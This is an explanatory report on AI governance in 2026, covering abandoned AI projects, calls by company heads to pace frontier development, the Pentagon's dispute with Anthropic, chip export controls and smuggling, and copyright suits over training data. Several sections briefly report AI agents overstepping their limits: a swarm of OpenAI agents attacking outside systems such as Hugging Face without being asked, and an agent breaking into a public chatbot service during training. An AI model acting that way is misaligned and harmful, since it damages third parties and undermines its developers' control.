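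The first set came from searching a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for responses such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". It contains 91 abandoned systems and excludes those that the owner only changed or brought back. The second set came from an anonymous survey of people who work on AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five more that respondents thought the organization should have abandoned.

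The table shows how many abandoned systems each kind of reason contributed to. Most systems were abandoned for several reasons. Where the paper gives two different counts, the table shows a range.

| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Survey (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or others | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 23–26 | 11 |
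| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |
| Priorities and politics within the organization | 3–10 | 8 |

The difference comes largely from where the cases were found. A database of controversies naturally contains ethical complaints, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use when the owner dropped them. The survey included projects that outsiders had never heard of, and most of those ended because they didn't work well enough or cost too much. Twelve cases from volunteers are far too few to estimate how common each reason is, but the contrast fits the Google and facial recognition episodes, in which public criticism affected products the public knew about.

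Stated reasons can also understate the role of ethical concerns. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation, but when Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that people who want an organization to drop a harmful system might do well to emphasize its cost.

Companies often abandon AI projects only temporarily. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected their organizations to revive a project once they had more time or staff. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

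### The calls for pacing

By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for limits on their whole industry. In July more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined them.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wanted independent evaluators working inside each company, shared limits among companies in democracies, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

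Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law requiring companies to assess a model's risks before training it. The government could block dangerous models, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work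 before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

In 2022, Google's executives had talked about wrong answers, whereas these men talked about losing control of the technology. If they were sincere, which their critics doubt, the limits they proposed would be deliberate safety rules rather than incidental restrictions.

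### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has made the charge most prominently. In September he called the alarm a political ploy and suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had helped set it off, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

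The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the rules could protect Anthropic from competition with open-source models, which anyone can download, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, $1 billion over five years. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic would be both the Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it.

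The argument about fixed costs is sound for audits and paperwork, though a law could exempt small developers. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would burden Anthropic heavily but not a startup that isn't building the most powerful models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, which would be an odd request if Anthropic wanted a single law written to suit it.

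Limits on capability are more open to suspicion. If every leading company has to stop at the same level of capability, none of them can overtake the others, and each saves the money it would have spent trying. Such a limit could be good for the companies' profits and still make everyone safer. Competition law exists partly to prevent such arrangements, so *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to cooperate without breaking it.

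Other critics, such as Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, think the companies are asking for too little. Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. He responded to Amodei's essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Which commitments cost something

A company gives up little by asking for a law until the law passes, especially when passage looks unlikely. It gives up more by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its standard name, a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If a company slows down anyway and really gives something up, that is evidence that its concern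 is sincere.

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice so far is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gains most of its basic abilities. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety and security work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

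The delay is less convincing than it first appears. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports, citing the essay's notes, that smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time. Part of the purpose was to protect the model from theft, which Anthropic would want even if it cared only about profit. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

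OpenAI's pause is even harder to interpret. The company disclosed that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position. But InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. A company that stops to fix a fault may be acting responsibly, but it may also have little choice. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay.

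Evaluators working inside a company could make such claims easier to believe, because they could see its real schedule and report a broken promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment but writes that neither company has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them.

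The best evidence that a company is sincere would be a sacrifice that outsiders can verify and that brings the company no other benefit. The six-week delay comes closest, and the general calls for regulation are the weakest evidence.

### Models that stay inside the company

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which kept a dangerous tool away from most criminals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many staff members no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for the companies' own use, and others wanted to stop training them.

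These proposals would have very different effects. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, which matters a great deal if the danger is that someone will use it to build a weapon or break into a bank. It offers much less protection against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and were running an unreleased model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

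Withholding a model can also speed up AI development. An unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and models with such abilities can also help with AI research. A company that stops selling its best model can build a better one with the computing power that customers would have used. When Google withheld LaMDA, this risk was small because the model could not have done much to improve itself.

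Holding products back can, however, slow a company's research, because sales pay for it and investors may hesitate to fund a company that cannot sell its best work. But a company with plenty of cash can go a long time before this happens, and Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public. While a model is held back, outsiders cannot look for its faults, and voters and legislators may underestimate how advanced AI has become.

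Rules that restrict what a company does with its own models cover more of this danger than rules about release do. Under a new Anthropic rule, for example, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is short and Anthropic calls the rule experimental, but unlike withholding a product, it delays development itself.

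### The Pentagon's penalty

A government can also punish a company for its restraint. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions, and early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation can exclude a supplier from defense work. Congress created the power mainly to deal with companies that a hostile country might use for spying or sabotage.

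Anthropic sued, and courts have ruled both ways. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

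The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond this dispute. Developers make a model refuse dangerous requests by influencing how it behaves, so almost any safeguard that a customer cannot remove might count as the same kind of risk. The government's worry is understandable because an army cannot depend on a weapon that its supplier might switch off in a war. But the government could have addressed that worry by buying from another company, without designating this one a danger.

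The penalty makes Anthropic's restraint stronger evidence of sincerity. Before the dispute, a skeptic could dismiss its limits on military use as advertising. Keeping them became much more expensive once the government had threatened its business, and an insincere company would probably have dropped them. But Anthropic could afford to keep them. Its record sale of shares in November suggests that most investors did not expect the designation to ruin it, and some customers and recruits may have admired the refusal.

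For other companies, the case is mostly a deterrent. A smaller developer that depends on government contracts could not survive the same treatment, so it has reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. Competitors are also ready to take the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, although Altman said it contained similar limits.

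The designation penalized limits on how a customer uses a model, but it did not penalize training the next model more slowly. A cautious executive might therefore still delay research but avoid writing firm limits into a government contract. The remaining restraint would then be the kind that is hardest for outsiders to verify and easiest for the company to abandon.

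## Export controls on AI chips

American companies, and foreign ones that rely on American technology, need a US license to supply the best AI chips to China. The US government adopted these controls for military reasons and to stay ahead of China. They also limit how fast Chinese companies can build powerful models, but they don't restrict the American companies that lead the field. The controls have the force of law, but since 2025 the government has changed them almost as freely as companies change their own promises.

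### Why chips are easier to control than models

Few companies can make the chips used to train AI models, although anyone can copy a model once it is trained. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and a handful of other American firms design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Restrictions on any one of these companies can hold back the whole industry, whereas a zoning board can stop only one building. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia, and considerable influence over TSMC and ASML because they depend on American technology.

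In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It said that China was using such technology to modernize its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights, but it did not cite the risk of losing control of AI.

Regulators define an advanced chip mainly by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on a version of the H100 and sold it to China as the H800. A year later, regulators dropped the connection test and added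 a limit on performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores under 2,400 but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them.

### Reversals since 2025

The Trump administration has loosened and tightened the controls several times. The table draws on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* and Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

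| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20, which stops most sales |
| May 2025 | Declines to enforce a Biden rule that would have required licenses worldwide |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again and proposes taking 15% of the revenue |
| November 2025 | Blocks the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips |
| December 2025 | Allows the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, for a 25% fee |
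| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies in other countries |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for exporting the H200. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, previously refused export licenses for such chips by default. Since January it has judged applications case by case if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sales to China may not exceed half of the chip's sales in the United States or delay any American order. An American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. The government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

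The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know that a foreign data center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a license or drop the customers. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

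The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for authority to regulate it. Two bills with support in both parties, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add more controls. The Chip Security Act would require chip companies to verify where their products are and report any diversion. In late November, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defense bill.

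China has responded partly with controls of its own. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics, to the United States. It suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce. China has also discouraged its companies from buying chips that Washington allows them to buy. After the United States lifted the H20 ban, China restricted imports of the chip. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that in January 2026 officials told some companies they would approve the H200 only in special circumstances, such as university research. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that regulators also considered letting companies import Nvidia's chips only if they bought Chinese ones too.

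### Where the interests diverged

A 25% fee does not make a chip less useful to an army. Officials defended the H200 decision as a compromise, arguing that sending China no American chips would help its leading chip designer, Huawei, win customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tighter controls, argued that American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's chips. It said China will keep up demand for its own chips by ordering companies to buy them, and Huawei cannot make enough to meet that demand.

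If that is right, the sales served trade and Nvidia more than security. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China had fallen from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion by late 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the Chinese market could soon be worth $50 billion a year. Huang also argues on strategic grounds that the world's AI should run on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the government was sending "mixed signals" about its goal, because it reopened chip sales in January while Congress was trying to close off rentals.

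By November, government departments disagreed openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department had earlier paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of sending chips to China, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. Huang lost his job over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and regained it 11 days later with President Trump's help.

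On December 3 Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had said for years that there was no evidence of this. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part.

### China's computing power

Estimates of China's compute depend on what the analyst counts. Most use H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips in the country where they end up. The Institute for Progress counts everything Chinese companies can use, including rented chips abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, both from the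 newsletter ChinaTalk, give its own estimates.

| Quantity | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | About 10% in China, 72% in the United States | Epoch AI used customs records and added China's own production |
| Compute available to Chinese companies in 2026 | 4.6 million H100 equivalents | The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals (ServerNews) |
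| The same, in an earlier estimate | 2.7 or 2.8 million | At ChinaTalk, one analyst counted chips and another estimated how much the companies' work required |
| Rented share | 24%, or about a fifth | The institute's count (Mint) and ChinaTalk's model |
| Smuggled share | 22% | The institute's count (Mint) |

ChinaTalk's two early figures match closely, but the second analyst published a day after the first and admitted to a lot of guesswork. In April the newsletter put the rented share at over a third, then later revised it to a fifth, which gives some idea of how uncertain these numbers are.

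Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated it in two ways. The first started with the chips that indictments and news reports described as missing or diverted by the end of 2025, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced that figure for allegations that might be false, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one sold, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

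Much of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, are similar, but the three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the center's figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers from the center's work.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Such shipments can escape notice even when officials inspect the servers. In December 2025 an American officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to verify a company's servers. An indictment alleges that the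 officer saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines, which had gone to China. The United States had eight such officers worldwide last year and expects to have 20 by the end of this year.

### Models, efficiency and Chinese chips

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It also puts the American advantage in compute at about sixteenfold. If, for illustration, the compute behind the best models grew fourfold a year, a company with a sixteenth of the compute would be two years behind.

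Part of the explanation is that American companies divide their compute among more customers and more competing projects. The Institute for Progress also emphasizes distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China rejects American accusations that its companies do this maliciously. Distillation can help a company follow closely but not overtake, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

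Efficiency is another reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some of the best American models with one that it said cost about $6 million to train, excluding earlier research. DeepSeek used H800s, the chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers made up for much of the lost speed by scheduling the work so that the chips kept computing while data moved between them. The model also used only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for each piece of text.

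The controls probably encouraged this work, but they were not the only cause. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that China's interest in efficient models also came from a shortage of capital and the government's priorities, not just limited compute. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. A more efficient method helps whoever has the most chips, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

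China's own chips have improved but remain scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Critics say the controls speed up China's move to self-reliance. Chinese companies did work harder on their own designs after 2022, but China had already wanted its own chip industry for years, and controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many chips it can make.

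The November rule could widen the gap considerably. ChinaTalk modeled how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute in large clusters, and found a delay of slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually stops. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies could still distill or steal American models. An exemption for chips used only to recommend content, such as videos, could also let Chinese companies keep renting a lot of compute. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents chips in Malaysia and both recommends videos and builds advanced models.

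Rhodium Group modeled two policies to 2030. If the United States enforced its rules strictly and stopped selling the H200, its advantage over China would grow from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030, it would range from fivefold if China's chip production grew quickly to seventeenfold if it grew slowly. If Trump let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the advantage would fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. In the long run, the advantage depends about as much on China's chip production as on American enforcement.

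### Slowing only one side

When the United States blocks a chip from going to China, Nvidia can usually sell it to someone else, because buyers, including American AI companies, want more chips than TSMC can make. Data centers in Malaysia that expect to lose their Chinese tenants are already looking for American ones, and Mint reports that the data centers may have to cut prices to attract them. So the controls shift some AI work from China, which is behind, to the United States, which is ahead, and may hardly reduce the world's total compute.

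How much the controls improve safety depends on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is that the most advanced model escapes control, they do little, since American companies build that model and may get cheaper compute. If the danger is that many groups acquire a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons, the controls help more, because Chinese companies usually release their best models for anyone to download. Those companies will probably match Claude Mythos within months, and any delay the controls cause gives defenders more time to fix the weaknesses such a model could find.

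Supporters of a slowdown have another reason to favor the controls, since a longer American lead would allow more waiting. In September Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pass them. If each 60-to-90-day wait in his proposed law set American companies back by its full length and China kept its pace, a lead of six and a half months would be gone after two or three generations of models.

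This argument assumes that the leading country will use its lead to be more cautious. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China will always make the lead seem too small. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks has put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

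The record so far supports Qian. In the four years the controls have been in force, Congress has passed no law to slow the most advanced AI. The clearest use of the margin is Anthropic's six-week training delay, which came only this autumn. But the record is a weak test, because few people thought the early models dangerous enough to justify waiting. Amodei believes a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since those models were too limited to teach researchers much about the risks.

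In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead lasts, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that getting ahead without them makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and that companies often find clear rules helpful. He also argues that a country racing toward AI it cannot control endangers itself along with everyone else.

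Abiri's last point is his strongest, since a country gains nothing by being first to lose control. His evidence about the lead is weaker now. The gap in test scores narrowed, but Chinese models are still about six months behind nearly two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Chips also spread more slowly than software, so a lead in compute may outlast a lead in methods.

If he is right that audits and testing hardly slow a company, the United States could require them immediately, without first holding China back. That would weaken one argument for the controls. A larger lead would be necessary only for measures that slow development on purpose, such as waiting periods.

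One-sided controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making. But the United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. The two governments can cooperate to some extent despite the controls. In September they set up a hotline to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but he still wants the controls to stay.

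### Using trade controls to verify a safety agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would need to know where the other's advanced chips were, who was using them and what they were computing. Enforcing export controls already requires some of this information.

- **Location.** Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets owners verify the identity and location of their chips, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now require it of foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI compute.
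- **Users.** The November rule makes suppliers keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them.
- **Amount of compute.** The rule's limit of 760 H100s is far below what the largest models need. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that define a powerful model in Utah's proposed law. The limit applies to each data center or linked group, though, so a company could rent chips in several places.

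None of this reveals what a chip is computing. To make that possible to check, a chip might store, at regular intervals, a fingerprint of the model it was training. An inspector could then rerun small parts of the training to see whether they matched what the company had reported. Engineers would have to design the system so that the owner could not fake the records and the inspector could not steal the model. Such chips would take years to replace existing ones, so governments would need to start well before they signed an agreement.

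Trade enforcement is also one-sided, whereas an agreement would have to bind both the United States and China. The November rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, where most AI compute is located. China would want to inspect those, and it distrusts American tools. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. China might accept an international body more readily than the Commerce Department, but both governments would still have to let it in.

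Smuggling would make it hard to count chips accurately from the start. A million unrecorded H100 equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range, would be enough to train very large models in secret. The chips Huawei makes are outside the American system, so the more of them China produces, the smaller the share of its compute American tools could monitor.

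## Copyright and privacy law applied to AI training

Besides chips, AI developers need large amounts of text, images and video to train their models. Much of this material is copyrighted, and much of it describes identifiable people. To train on a book, a company has to copy it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. To use personal data in Europe, it needs a reason the law accepts. A novelist can therefore sue an AI company, and a privacy regulator can order it to stop, whatever either thinks about catastrophic risk. Unlike export controls, which only a government can impose, copyright suits can come from any copyright owner. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks these suits, had counted 90 in the United States by March 10, 2026.

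### Two rulings about books

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* lists the four factors that judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor favors a transformative use, meaning one that does something new with the material.

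In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The *Order on Fair Use*, which Judge William Alsup issued in June 2025, found that the company had knowingly downloaded at least seven million pirated copies from two online collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books.

Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. He found that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" and comparing it to a person who reads books, remembers their themes and style, and writes something new. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since the scan only replaced the paper copy, but keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Anthropic could have bought those books, and that fair use does not excuse taking what a company could have paid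 for.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors, but he said future plaintiffs might win by showing market dilution. This is the harm a model can do to authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copies a sentence from theirs. The thirteen authors lost because they had presented "no meaningful evidence" of it, according to the passage reproduced by Barry Sookman (2025). Chhabria expected training without permission to be illegal in many circumstances.

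AI companies had warned that such rulings would halt the technology. The judge most sympathetic to the authors' argument called this "ridiculous" in the Kadrey decision (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), reasoning that companies that expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, agrees. Authors Alliance is less confident, and its *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) cites evidence that the cost and logistics of licensing would be prohibitive. If that is right, developers would probably turn to large publishers that can license thousands of works in one contract, and leave out everyone else.

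### What the claims cost

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. It covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, before fees, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of those books but kept any claims about what its models produce. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

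The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but lets it keep its Claude models unchanged. Some authors asked the court to order the deletion of models or to forbid training on scanned books, and the judge replied that the settlement could not do either. Anthropic stated that it had not trained any of its commercial models on the two pirate collections.

Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so the possible sums vary widely. The table compares the settlement with other claims against Anthropic. The figures for the lyrics come from Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026) and Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026).

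| Claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bartz books at the usual legal minimum of $750 each | $0.36 billion |
| Bartz settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Bartz books at the legal maximum of $150,000 each | $72 billion |
| Music publishers' suit over more than 20,000 songs | Over $3 billion |
| Suit over 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley | $0.05 billion |

The $1.5 billion settlement was a serious expense for Anthropic when it agreed to pay. In September 2025 the company said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. But it also announced $13 billion of new investment that month, and the settlement is less than 2% of what it raised by selling shares in November 2026. The cost would matter even less to a larger company. Meta's capital spending in 2025, much of it for data centers, was about $72 billion, so the settlement equals about eight days of that spending.

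The maximum award of $72 billion was about 40% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in September 2025. A court was unlikely to award the full amount, but the possibility helps explain why Anthropic settled even though it had won on the question of training. The authors also had reasons to settle, because they could have lost at trial or spent years on appeals, and a bankrupt defendant could not have paid them. Copyright law can threaten a developer's survival, but both sides usually do better by settling first.

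Obeying Alsup's rule from the start would have cost Anthropic far less: at a hypothetical $20 a copy, all 482,460 books would have cost under $10 million. His ruling penalizes piracy heavily but lets any company that can afford books and scanners train lawfully at low cost.

### The decisions of 2026

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had written using headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. The Third Circuit held that this was not fair use because ROSS was using the headnotes to build a replacement for Westlaw. *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the court refused on December 2 to reconsider.

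The ruling has little bearing on Claude or ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* points out that ROSS's product only returned passages from existing court opinions, and that the judges distinguished it from models that write new text. But the Third Circuit did count the loss of license fees that Thomson Reuters might have earned from AI developers as a harm. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the two California rulings. Chhabria had called the argument circular because nobody owes a fee for a fair use, so a missing fee cannot show that the use was unfair. Whether owners can charge for training generative models will largely depend on which view prevails.

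Several larger cases are still undecided:

- **News articles.** In September OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that training on them was fair use. The Justice Department supported OpenAI, and Curry, in *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini*, reports its argument that restrictions could help foreign rivals. On December 4 another appeals court revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles, according to Weld (2026), in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*.
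- **Song lyrics.** The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reports that Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments about Claude on October 21 but did not rule. In November a judge dismissed the publishers' separate suit over 20,000 songs but let them try again (Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).
- **European law.** An adviser to the EU's highest court, Maciej Szpunar, gave an opinion on Google's Gemini chatbot on November 3. He thought that European law generally allows training on copyrighted works, though Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* notes that owners can opt out. Gemini's answers may still infringe if they recognizably reuse an article's wording. The court will rule in the coming months and does not have to follow him.

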